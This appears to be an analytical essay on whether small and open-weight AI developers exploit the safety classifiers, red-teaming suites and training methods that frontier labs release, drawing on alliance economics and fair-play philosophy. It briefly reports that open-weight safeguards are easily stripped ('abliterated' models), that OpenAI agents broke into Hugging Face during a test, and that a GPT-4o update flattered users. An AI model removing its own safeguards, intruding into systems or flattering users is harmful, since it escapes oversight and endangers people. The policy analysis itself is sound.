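# Smaller and Open-Weight AI Developers' Reliance on Safety Tools Released by Frontier Laboratories

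## The tools, the developers and the terms

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, publish some of the tools they use to keep those models from doing harm. Smaller developers, who have far less money, staff and computing power, use these tools, sometimes without publishing comparable work. There are three rival views of this practice, and which one looks right depends a good deal on the tool and the developer.

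A hypothetical company of ten people wants to sell veterinary clinics an assistant that answers pet owners' questions. It downloads Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights), which Meta released in August 2026 for use on local machines, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The company then assembles a rudimentary safety programme, writing almost none of it itself. It adds Llama Guard 4, a separate, free model from Meta that labels each question and answer as safe or unsafe. Before launch, it looks for weaknesses with Model Risk Bench, a free testing suite that NVIDIA built with Microsoft and other partners and launched in December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Finally, it cuts a large developer's published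 safety policy down to two pages about its own product.

### Four kinds of tool

While a product is running, a safety classifier reads what users type, what the model answers, or both, and the product's own code determines what happens to messages labeled unsafe. Developers can simply download a classifier. Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the page that accompanies the model. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page offers it as a hosted service for $0.18 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), so screening 50 million tokens a month costs nine dollars. Some classifiers require more work from the deployer (whoever runs the model in a product). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy that the deployer must supply, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write one.

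Developers run a red-teaming tool before release and again after each change to the model. It sends the model large numbers of prompts meant to make it misbehave and records which ones succeed. The software is often free, but running it uses computing time, and the developer must find someone to read the results and decide what to repair. Thinking Machines, the American start-up behind the open-weight model Inkling, reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it ran its own tests and also brought in four outside organisations to probe the model before release.

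A training recipe is a published method for changing how the model itself behaves. In constitution-style training, for instance, a model judges and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) outlines a related method, in which the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly and reason about them when they answer. A recipe is free to read, but using it takes data, a training run and people who know how to manage one. The veterinary company does no training, so it has no use for a recipe unless it starts to fine-tune (to train the downloaded model further on its own examples).

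A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It bears on decisions about a model, mainly whether to release it. Verdict reports that Meta says it assessed Muse Glimmer for open release under its own framework. Another developer could copy a framework's text in an afternoon, but to carry it out it would need the tests and somebody with the authority to hold a product back. A ten-person deployer may get more from a plain list of things that can go wrong, such as the 30 risk types that Microsoft and NVIDIA set out in a joint paper. The list is on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone can propose changes to it, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

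A developer can get a copy of any of the four with little effort, but the work needed to use it ranges from a few lines of code for a ready-made classifier to a full training run for a recipe.

### Large or small, open or closed

An open-weight developer lets others download its model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A closed developer keeps the parameters on its own machines and sells access through an online service. Either kind of developer can be large or small.

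| Organisation | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Large | Open for Llama and Muse Glimmer; closed for Muse Spark as of August 2026 |
| Alibaba | Large | Open for many models in its Qwen family |
| NVIDIA | Large | Open for its Nemotron models |
| Mistral | Smaller | Open for many models |
| Thinking Machines | Smaller, with billions in funding | Open for Inkling; no promise about later models |
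| The veterinary company | Tiny; trains nothing | Uses open weights; its customers only reach its server |

A company can have both open and closed models, as Meta does. It trained the open-weight Muse Glimmer on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* observed that, at the time, customers could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own service. Meta has since promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which most people think of as closed, also have open-weight models.

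Alibaba and NVIDIA are large open-weight developers that make safety tools of their own. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) released Qwen3Guard, a classifier for prompts and answers in English, Chinese and other languages. NVIDIA is one of the richest companies in the industry but not a frontier laboratory, and it said in an undated assessment of frontier risks that it had no frontier models under development. Smaller developers rely on it for more than safety tools. Mistral and Thinking Machines, for example, joined the coalition that NVIDIA (2026) set up to train an open model on its computing service.

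"Smaller" is also a loose word. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released anything, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), and it trained Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, from scratch. The full version needs 16 of NVIDIA's H200 processors or eight of the newer B300s, so the ten-person company could legally download it but would have nowhere to run it. Thinking Machines did a fair amount of its own safety testing, but like the veterinary company, it looks to other developers for a filter. In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which describes the model and its limits, the company acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests when a user wraps them in role-play, and it recommends putting a moderation tool "such as Llama Guard", which Meta makes, around the model.

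Much of what people call a small developer's reliance on others' safety tools is reliance by deployers, who may not have built the model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, separates those who build a model from those who adapt it, host it or build an application on it, and warns that some responsibilities may end up with none of them.

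### Public goods and private protection

Economists call something a public good when one party's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Free-riding means benefiting from a public good without contributing to its cost.

A published method comes very close to the pure case. If a thousand developers train their models against written principles, each has the whole method, and so does the laboratory that invented it. The laboratory also cannot withdraw the method. The same is true of a classifier released under a permissive licence. ROOST, a non-profit group for open safety tools, worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. The announcement *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents it as an advantage that the classifier joins a commons and "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

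Meta keeps some control over Llama Guard 4 through its licence. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Everyone else who distributes the classifier, or a product containing it, must display the words "Built with Llama", and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaches it. The user threshold therefore affects only a handful of Meta's biggest competitors, while the veterinary company just has to add a line to its website.

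When a company uses computing power to protect its own product, however, most of the benefit goes to that company and its users. OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total computing power in some of its launches. This made OpenAI's products safer, but it did not screen any messages for the veterinary company, since a processor busy with one company's traffic cannot check another's. Other people do get some benefit, because everyone is safer when a would-be poisoner gets no help.

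The ten-person company therefore avoids the cost of inventing and training the classifier, but it pays to run it and bears the consequences of its mistakes. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones, and its licence disclaims all warranties. A charge of free-riding can apply only to the inventing and training. Even that charge needs an argument, because a copy takes nothing away from the maker. The damage would have to come from costs that the maker cannot recover, or from research that nobody does because each developer is waiting for another to do it.

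### Why a filter stays behind when the model travels

A classifier and the model it guards are separate programs. The veterinary company's server sends each question to Llama Guard. If Llama Guard labels the question "safe", the server passes it to Muse Glimmer, then checks the answer in the same way before showing it. Pet owners cannot skip these checks because they can reach the model only through the server. The company is in roughly the same position with pet owners as OpenAI is with ChatGPT users.

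Anyone else, though, can download Muse Glimmer and run it without a classifier, because the classifier is a separate step that the veterinary company chose to add. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as very valuable to release alongside open-weight models but "trivial" for users to disable. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, goes further in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He compares an open-weight model to a helper whom you take home and use as you like, and calls the safeguards "effectively meaningless". That seems about right for someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, but it is too strong for the clinics' assistant, where the filter stays on and works.

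Safety training does come with the weights, since it is part of them, but users can undo it too. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, to test what others might do, and concluded that nobody should treat a model's refusals as a durable safeguard. In its tests, the altered versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models do, but that result reflects Inkling's modest abilities and would not carry over to a much stronger model. Other people routinely remove refusals from models. According to CBS News, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model that has lost its refusals.

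The developer of an open-weight model cannot take a release back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than three million times a month, for which OpenAI has no such option.

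Training recipes that keep dangerous material out of the training data may hold up better, because the model never learns the material and a later user has less to uncover. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and one in which it did not work on gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, which is interested in the approach, credits earlier work on it to Anthropic, the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. An open-weight developer that wants to protect the public therefore has more to gain from other organizations' training recipes than from their filters, which protect only the customers of deployers who use them.

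### Three views of the borrowing

On one view, smaller developers exploit the large ones, because the large developers pay for the research and everyone shares the result. This is close to what the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser meant by exploitation, where the largest member of a group bears a greater share of the cost than it receives of the benefit.

A more relaxed view is that a company that relies on these tools has wronged nobody, because the laboratories released them for that purpose. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets anyone use, change and deploy it. Partnership on AI lists providing safety tools to later users as one of the strategies open to a model's maker, and gives Llama Guard as its example.

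Some people also doubt that anyone can borrow safety at all. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a joint paper that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, Help Net Security reports, and a downloaded tool addresses only part of that. If this is right, the veterinary company may believe it has borrowed safety work that it still has to do itself.

These views differ on facts as well as on fairness. Supporting the complaint of exploitation requires figures for how much smaller developers take and how much they give back, and the complaint is weaker if the large laboratories themselves take a great deal from universities and open-source groups. The more relaxed view is harder to defend if free tools lead developers to drop safety work they would otherwise have done. Whether the doubt about borrowing is justified depends on how each tool works and how well it performs with models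 or in settings that its makers never tested.

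## The view that borrowing without contributing exploits the large developers

A frontier laboratory pays people to design, train and test a safety classifier, and then gives it away. A smaller developer puts the classifier around its own model, sells a product that competes with the laboratory's, and publishes nothing about what it learns. On the view that this is exploitation, the smaller developer is taking advantage of the laboratory's concern about safety. The laboratory cannot easily respond by doing less, because it wants AI to be safe whoever builds it. Other developers can therefore leave more of the work to a laboratory that cares more about safety.

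The argument here is a reconstruction that draws on the economics of alliances and on moral philosophy. The economic part, which explains why the cost would fall on the largest developer, is much stronger than the philosophical part, which is needed to show that somebody is doing wrong.

### Why the largest member pays

In the 1960s, many observers complained that the United States was bearing too much of NATO's costs. Some attributed this to American virtue or to its allies' irresponsibility. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked whether each country's self-interest alone could explain the imbalance.

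In one economic model of alliances, defence is a public good, because a force that deters an attack on one member also deters attacks on the others. Each country buys defence until one more unit is worth less to it than the unit costs. An ally's spending gives the country some defence free, which works like a rise in income, and the country spends part of the saving on other things. Each member's spending therefore depends on what the others spend, and they settle at levels that no member wants to change.

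Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate the result with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs. Big Atlantis values defence more. Once it has bought the amount it wants for itself, there is already more defence than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none.

A numerical example with two AI developers illustrates the same reasoning. Let G be the total amount of safety work that both can use. The large developer gains 10·ln(G) from it and the small one gains 2·ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as G grows. Each unit of work costs its supplier 1. One more unit is worth about 10/G to the large developer and 2/G to the small one. Working alone, each stops when that value falls to 1, so the large developer supplies 10 units and the small one supplies 2.

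Now suppose each developer can use the other's work. If they start with 10 and 2, the total is 12, the last unit is worth less than 1 to either of them, and both cut back. The large developer will not let the total fall below 10, but at that level a unit is worth only 0.2 to the small developer, so the small one keeps cutting and the large one replaces whatever it drops. They end at 10 and 0. The large developer bears 100% of the cost and receives 83% of the benefit (10 parts in 12), which is burden exploitation in the economists' sense. Olson (2008) calls it the "exploitation of the great by the small" in the dictionary entry *collective action*.

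The total is also too low, because the two developers stop at 10 units. A unit is worth 12/G to them together, so the efficient amount is 12. In the table, a developer's net gain is what the safety work is worth to it minus what it pays. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows matter.

| Arrangement | Large pays | Small pays | Large's net gain | Small's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
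| Each works alone | 10 | 2 | 13.03 | −0.61 |
| Each uses the other's work and decides for itself | 10 | 0 | 13.03 | 4.61 |
| They supply 12 units and split the whole cost 10 to 2 | 10 | 2 | 14.85 | 2.97 |
| They supply 12 units and split only the cost of the last two, 10 to 2 | 11.67 | 0.33 | 13.18 | 4.64 |

The large developer was going to supply 10 units anyway, so it is as well off with a free-rider as it was alone. It can only complain that the small developer failed to help, because the small developer has taken nothing from it.

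The small developer would lose by paying a proportional share of the whole cost, so it will not volunteer out of self-interest alone. Both developers gain if they share only the cost of the extra work, as Olson and Zeckhauser recommend for alliances. The gain here is tiny, about 0.19 for the two together, but it grows quickly with the number of free-riders, so the model gives more reason to worry about small developers collectively than about any one of them. With fifty small developers of the same kind, the efficient total is 110, but the large developer still supplies 10 and the others nothing. The large developer then pays the whole cost and gets 9% of the benefit, and 100 units of worthwhile work go undone.

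Olson and Zeckhauser tested their prediction on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%, and across the alliance larger economies tended to spend larger shares (a rank correlation of 0.49). Their better evidence comes from NATO's pipelines and supply depots, whose cost members divided by negotiated percentages. Here smaller countries tended to pay a larger share of their income (a correlation of −0.54). This reversal may be partly because many of the smaller countries got to keep the facilities. Still, it is hard to explain by national character, since the same countries behaved quite differently when the cost was divided differently.

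### What the model leaves out

"Larger" in this model means placing a higher absolute value on the good. A country may do so because it has a higher income or because it borders the enemy. A start-up whose founders worry a lot about AI risk could therefore be the large member, and a rich company indifferent to the risk could be the free-rider. The numerical example also ignores income effects. A developer that has already spent heavily on safety will be more reluctant to spend again, while one that has received a lot of free work has money left over, some of which it may put into safety. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that these effects reduce the imbalance but do not remove it.

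The example also assumes that contributors benefit from their own work no more than everyone else does. But Portugal, which spent 7.7% of its national product on its military, the second-highest share in NATO, was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time. Laboratories may likewise have private reasons for releasing safety tools, and if so, their burden is smaller than it appears.

The argument also assumes that a unit of safety work is equally useful whoever does it. This is about right for a published training method, but wrong for the veterinary company's checks on its own assistant, which nobody at Meta can carry out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between problems that a single breakthrough can solve for everyone and problems where the world is only as safe as its weakest link. Finding a new method for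 making models robust is a breakthrough problem. Careless development that nobody is watching is a weakest-link problem, and a large developer cannot make up for it by spending more. Olson and Zeckhauser's result applies to breakthrough problems. In weakest-link problems, a small developer that does nothing leaves a gap that mostly harms the public.

The example also leaves out bargaining, in which the large developer might threaten to stop contributing unless the others contribute too. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that such threats usually favour the small members. A large member values the good more, so it loses more by withholding its contribution. It also has less to gain, since even a successful threat brings in only a small member's contribution. The United States, for example, could hardly threaten to disarm to make Luxembourg spend more on defence.

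A laboratory can withhold its safety tools more easily than an alliance can withhold protection. Once NATO's forces were defending Germany and France, it could not easily stop deterrence from covering Belgium. Meta, by contrast, could decline to publish Llama Guard 5 and still do safety research for its own products. The comparison with an alliance is therefore weakest for the tools that developers download, and it fits better for the general reduction in risk that everyone enjoys when the leading models are safe.

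AI developers differ from NATO members in a way that supports the exploitation view. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies want each other to survive, while firms in a concentrated market often gain when a rival fails. AI developers are both allies and rivals. If a smaller developer saves money on safety and uses it to undercut the laboratory that did the safety work, that laboratory loses sales and ends up worse off than it would have been alone.

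### From an uneven burden to an unfair one

Olson and Zeckhauser wrote that "no moral conclusions can follow solely from any purely logical model". They thought it would be inappropriate and useless to lecture small countries about their fair share, since large and small countries alike were following their interests. An argument that smaller developers act wrongly therefore needs a moral principle from outside the model.

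The principle of fair play is the obvious candidate for supporting this view. H.L.A. Hart proposed it in 1955 as a source of obligations that does not depend on promises. He argued that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) quotes and examines. Rawls supposes a just scheme that benefits everyone in it, works only if nearly everyone cooperates, and requires some sacrifice from each person. He also supposes that a person could share in the gains without doing his part. Rawls says that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do his part.

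Applied to safety tools, the argument runs like this:

1. AI developers are engaged in a joint enterprise of making AI safe, and taking part in it is costly.
2. The enterprise benefits smaller developers as well as large ones.
3. A smaller developer that downloads a safety tool accepts this benefit.
4. Whoever accepts the benefits of a joint enterprise owes a fair share of its costs.
5. Some smaller developers could pay their share and do not.

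Those developers would then be treating the others unfairly. The argument does not depend on anyone being harmed. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents ignored the ban. A resident who secretly waters his lawn hurts no one, but Simmons still thinks he wrongs the neighbours who obey the ban. Copying a classifier could likewise be unfair without harming anyone.

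Simmons suggests that one's share of the burden should be proportional to one's share of the benefit. In the numerical example, the small developer would owe one sixth of the total. A company of ten people among thousands of users might owe no more than an occasional report that the classifier wrongly blocked a question, such as one about dog medication.

### What a download establishes

The best-known objection to the principle of fair play comes from Robert Nozick. In his 1974 example, your neighbours find a public address system and start a daily programme of music, news and funny stories. Each of them gives up a day to run it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it, and now your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up the day, because otherwise people could put you in their debt by giving you benefits you never asked for.

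Simmons answers that Nozick overlooks the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting it. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the man has benefited but has not accepted anything. In Simmons's first rough account, a person accepts a benefit only if he wanted it, made some effort to get it, or at least did not try to avoid it. The neighbour at the window is a bystander, but a man who refuses to help pay for a public well and then fetches water from it has accepted a benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* uses the example to distinguish taking the water, which may be enough to create an obligation, from merely living near the well, which is not.

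By this test, the veterinary company accepted Llama Guard when it downloaded it, since it had looked for a classifier, agreed to Meta's licence and installed the tool. Nozick's objection concerns benefits people did not seek, so it does not apply to the company, and the exploitation view is right on this point.

But accepting a benefit only obliges a person to do his part in the scheme, and that part still has to be specified. The central case in Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) is a passenger who rides without a ticket on a public transport system that trusts people to pay. The passenger may leave nobody worse off, but is still unfair to those who paid. According to *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, philosophers broadly agree that fair play demands a contribution when the provider could have kept non-payers out. Before releasing its safety classifier, Meta could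 have done this by charging for it or keeping it private. Instead, it released the classifier on terms that require almost nothing of most companies. A company that meets those terms has done its part, and looks more like a passenger on a bus that the town has made free.

A defender of the exploitation view can reply that an obligation to contribute need not be stated. Among friends who take turns cooking dinner, a guest who eats at every house and never invites anyone back is behaving badly, even if nobody told them to reciprocate. This is a fair reply, but it depends on a shared understanding among AI developers that those who use published safety work will publish some in return when they can. Such an understanding may exist among research groups that read and build on each other's papers, but it is unlikely to extend to every business that installs a filter.

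### Two different benefits

The problem with the argument is that it treats two benefits as one. The first is the tool, which the smaller developer plainly accepts, but its maker has asked for almost nothing in exchange. The second is the lower level of danger from AI as a whole. The idea of a joint enterprise is more convincing here, since developers can take on real burdens by testing their models and delaying releases, and others gain from their restraint. But every developer receives this benefit without choosing to accept it, including those that never use another company's tools, much as the neighbours' broadcasts came through the window in Nozick's example.

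Some philosophers would drop the requirement of acceptance. Cullity describes a lake where pollution from fishing boats is affecting the catch. All the fishermen agree to stop polluting and help clean the water, except one, who says that he never asked for their help and will go on as before. Cullity thinks this man is acting unfairly, even though he has accepted nothing in any substantial sense and his own waste may be too slight to matter. In a later article, *Public goods and fairness*, Cullity goes further, arguing that it can be wrong to be unwilling to pay for public goods that one does not receive.

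Cullity adds a test to keep this from allowing people to charge others for any unrequested service. The test is whether practically everyone would be worse off if people treated all demands of the same kind as binding. He imagines elves who repair his shoes overnight, without being asked, and then charge him a reasonable price. He argues that refusing to pay is fair, because if everyone had to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, commerce would become hopelessly inefficient and practically everyone would be poorer. A general duty to help clean a shared lake has no such effect.

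The strength of the charge against smaller developers depends on how the demand is worded. A rule that every developer must do safety work in proportion to its means resembles the rule for the lake and would probably pass. A rule that whoever uses a free tool must repay its maker would probably fail, because programmers constantly build on free components, and many would avoid them, including safety tools, if each came with an open-ended obligation.

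Cullity's principle therefore gives the exploitation view its best moral support, but it changes the accusation to one of neglecting safety, whether or not the developer has borrowed anything. Under this principle, the veterinary company, which ran a classifier, is less at fault than a competitor that released the same assistant with no filter. Developers can also dispute what the shared good is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* records the objection that nobody has a duty to help produce a good while the group is still arguing about which goods to produce. A small developer that thinks the laboratories worry about the wrong dangers could raise this objection.

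### Consent and mutual gain

Developers who use Meta's classifier without contributing could be exploiting Meta even though Meta gave it away willingly and both sides may be better off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that people can exploit others through deals that both sides agree to and gain from. For example, a tow-truck driver who charges a motorist stranded in a blizzard twenty times the normal price takes unfair advantage of him, even though the motorist agrees to the deal and is rescued.

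Consent and mutual gain therefore do not rule out exploitation by the smaller developers, but Wertheimer's account also requires that the terms be unfair. In the blizzard example, the driver sets the price and the motorist cannot refuse it. When a laboratory releases a classifier, the laboratory sets the terms and the smaller developer can accept or decline them. The laboratory would most resemble the motorist if it had the bargaining weakness that Olson and Zeckhauser describe, in which the party that cares most cannot credibly threaten to stop contributing. A laboratory may be in that position on AI safety in general, but not on any particular tool, because it can choose not to release it.

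### Free-rider reasoning about AI

Blomquist and colleagues, mostly researchers in AI governance, apply the economic half of this reasoning to AI. They argue that markets may supply too little safety because the company that takes safety measures bears the cost, while many of the benefits go to others. Countries, companies and research institutions may all hold back because they know they can benefit from what others have paid for. Blomquist and colleagues also consider states that have enough at stake to provide a public good whatever anyone else does, like the large developer in the numerical example. Even these states may provide too little if rivalry pushes them into a race.

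They come closest to the exploitation view when they warn about incentives. If the world comes to regard AI safety as a public good, it may expect companies to keep paying for advances and to share them, and companies may then invest less. They worry that this could worsen free-riding and make concentrated safety efforts at leading institutions harder to justify. The prediction is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and present no data on companies' spending. It concerns how that expectation would affect research, not whether a company that downloads a classifier is doing anything wrong.

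Other parts of their paper weigh against the exploitation view. They think it reasonable to hold the most advanced AI organisations and the leading states chiefly responsible for safety, because these have the power to develop the technology safely, and they fear that talk of public goods could obscure that responsibility. If a laboratory's models create much of the danger, then its safety spending goes partly towards reducing risks it created, and to that extent smaller developers who benefit from the spending are not free-riding.

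Sharing safety tools could also conceal a different failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases where some people produce a good and others free-ride from cases where everyone waits and nobody produces it. The second kind has no free riders because there is no good to use. Download counts would show how many developers use Llama Guard, but they wouldn't show that no developer, large or small, has built a classifier for a neglected language.

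### Cost, ability and failure to contribute

For the charge of exploitation to hold against a particular developer, its borrowing must first make the large developer spend or lose something it otherwise would not have. Research behind a classifier that Meta needed for its own products counts for little. Staff time spent preparing a public release would count, as would customers lost to a competitor that used its savings to lower its prices. The veterinary company takes no customers from Meta. A laboratory could more reasonably resent Mistral and Thinking Machines, because they sell models.

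The developer must also be able to contribute. A company that trains no models cannot publish a training recipe, and it would be unreasonable to blame it for that. It might still be able to report the errors it finds, if its customers' privacy allows. A start-up with two billion dollars can do much more, and if each developer's fair share depends on how much it benefits, it also owes more.

Finally, the developer must have failed to contribute. A company's silence about its safety work is weak evidence of this, because it may have done the work and kept it private, or given money, test data or corrections to a shared project without announcing it. The charge best fits a well-funded developer that competes with the laboratories, relies on their tools and keeps its own findings private. Thinking Machines meets the first two conditions but is a poor example of a free-rider, because it published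 its Inkling safety test results, which other open-weight developers can use.

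## The view that borrowing is what the releases were for

A laboratory that releases a safety tool hopes other companies will use it. On this view, a smaller developer that downloads the tool and gives nothing back has still done what the laboratory wanted. The laboratory would have more reason to be disappointed if nobody downloaded it. The laboratories' statements and licences support this reading, and economists have explained why a company might profit from giving such things away.

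### What the makers have said

In July 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard, which detects attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Meta said in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) that it wanted to help developers protect their products from people who try to exploit Llama. Developers had told Meta that the tools work best when tailored to a product, so it also published instructions for adapting them.

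When gpt-oss-safeguard came out, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "safety tools should be available for all to study, modify and reuse", according to *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. Many developers find it hard to write the policy that the classifier applies, so OpenAI later published six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt, translate and add to these policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). One of its outside advisers, everyone.ai, has written another policy on chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much.

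Anthropic's company values include a broader aim, which is to start a "race to the top" on safety, in which developers compete to be the safest. A company that copies Anthropic's training methods or safety framework helps bring this about, even if it never publishes a paper.

Companies tend to describe their own releases favorably, so these statements are weak evidence of why they released the tools, but better evidence that they permitted others to use them. A company that releases a tool to win customers has still given it away, and can't reasonably object later when others use it.

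### Licence terms

OpenAI released its safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. A company that passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files it has changed. If it sues someone for patent infringement over the software, it loses the patent rights the licence grants it. Otherwise it can build the classifier into a paid product and keep its improvements secret, without contacting OpenAI.

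Meta's licence for Llama Guard 4 is stricter. A company must display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. If it uses the classifier to train a model that it then distributes, that model's name must begin with "Llama". These terms give Meta publicity and some control, but they do not require anyone to share improvements, report errors or do safety research.

Either company could have asked for more. The GNU General Public License, which dates from 1989, requires anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source code on the same terms. Programmers use it because they want improvements to come back to the community, and a laboratory could write a similar condition for a classifier. Meta set a user threshold for its biggest competitors, so it did consider which borrowers it didn't want. It let smaller competitors in, though it could have excluded them too.

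### Why a laboratory would give a tool away

OpenAI developed the approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard for its own products, where an internal tool called Safety Reasoner still uses it. For the release, OpenAI also spent months with the non-profit ROOST finding out what developers needed, testing the model and writing documentation, but this work does not increase with the number of users. Hugging Face hosts the download and each user pays for its own computing, so another user costs OpenAI almost nothing.

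An accident at one company can also harm other laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. NVIDIA had not caused the incident, but within days it launched an alliance to develop shared defences. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, later said Washington was discussing new laws for both open and closed models and NVIDIA wanted "to get ahead of the conversation". If one company's failure can lead to new rules for all of them or make the public distrust them all, a laboratory benefits when its free classifier prevents a scandal at a start-up. In this case, though, a frontier laboratory caused the accident, so smaller developers have as much reason to worry about large laboratories as large laboratories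 have to worry about them.

These reasons apply to anything that makes AI safer. A maker can also benefit in ways that others don't share. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why people give away software they could sell. One reason they gave was reputation, since public work can help a programmer impress employers and investors. Another was that a company may release code to increase demand for something else it sells.

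Meta's classifiers fit the second explanation fairly well. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from its Llama 3.1 model and included it in the sample systems that developers copy when they start using Llama, which makes Llama easier to adopt. NVIDIA sells the processors that companies use to run many kinds of model, so it gains when more companies feel able to run an open model safely.

Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh, who study innovation, argued in 2003 that people who contribute to an open-source project learn from the work and help decide where the project goes, while people who only download the result do neither. Contributors therefore still have these reasons to take part when free-riders copy the product. OpenAI called gpt-oss-safeguard a research preview and said it wanted feedback. SafetyKit, Tomoro and the chat service Discord had tested early versions, and outside developers tried it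 at a hackathon in December 2025. Companies that use the classifier to apply their own rules to their users' messages try it on material OpenAI would probably never have seen, but OpenAI learns from this only if they report back.

Makers can also gain influence over standards. Meta wrote in 2024 that the industry should agree on a common list of hazards, and it trained Llama Guard 3 to detect categories from an emerging standard. Developers that use the classifier unchanged also adopt those categories. OpenAI gave up some of this influence with gpt-oss-safeguard, because users supply their own rules. It regained part of that influence five months later with the teen-safety policies, which give users a set of rules to start from.

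### The two-developer example with a private return

Todd Sandler and other economists built such private returns into the theory of alliances from the 1970s onward. In their joint-products model, one activity produces both a public benefit and a private one. A country's army, for example, may help deter an attack on the whole alliance and also rescue people from floods at home. The country will then pay for some of the army even if a larger ally already provides enough deterrence. The larger the private part of the benefit, the more closely each member's share of the cost should match its share of the benefit. Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that NATO's richest members had stopped bearing clearly disproportionate burdens by around the end of the 1960s. They linked this change to a greater reliance on conventional forces.

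The earlier numerical example can also include a private return. The large developer still gains 10·ln(G) from the total, G, and the small one still gains 2·ln(G). Each now gains a further ln(x) from its own contribution, x, through reputation or what it learns.

A developer stops contributing when the combined public and private value of another unit falls to its cost of 1. For the large developer this means 10/G + 1/x = 1, so it supplies G/(G − 10). By the same reasoning, the small one supplies G/(G − 2). The two amounts add up to G, so G² − 14G + 32 = 0. The solution in which both contributions are positive is G = 7 + √17, or about 11.12. The large developer supplies 9.90 units and the small one 1.22.

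| Case | Large supplies | Small ones supply | Large's share of the cost | Large's share of the public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small developer, no private return | 10 | 0 | 100% | 83% |
| One small developer, private return | 9.90 | 1.22 | 89% | 83% |
| Fifty small developers, no private return | 10 | 0 | 100% | 9% |
| Fifty small developers, private return | 1.23 | 51.95 | 2% | 9% |

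With one small developer, the large one still contributes more than its share, but the gap has narrowed from 17 percentage points to six. Its net gain is about 1.1 units higher than it would be alone, because the small developer's work replaces some of its own. The small developer still supplies less than the 3 units it would have supplied on its own. Richard Cornes and Sandler called members like this "easy riders". The total is still below the 14 units that would be best for the two together.

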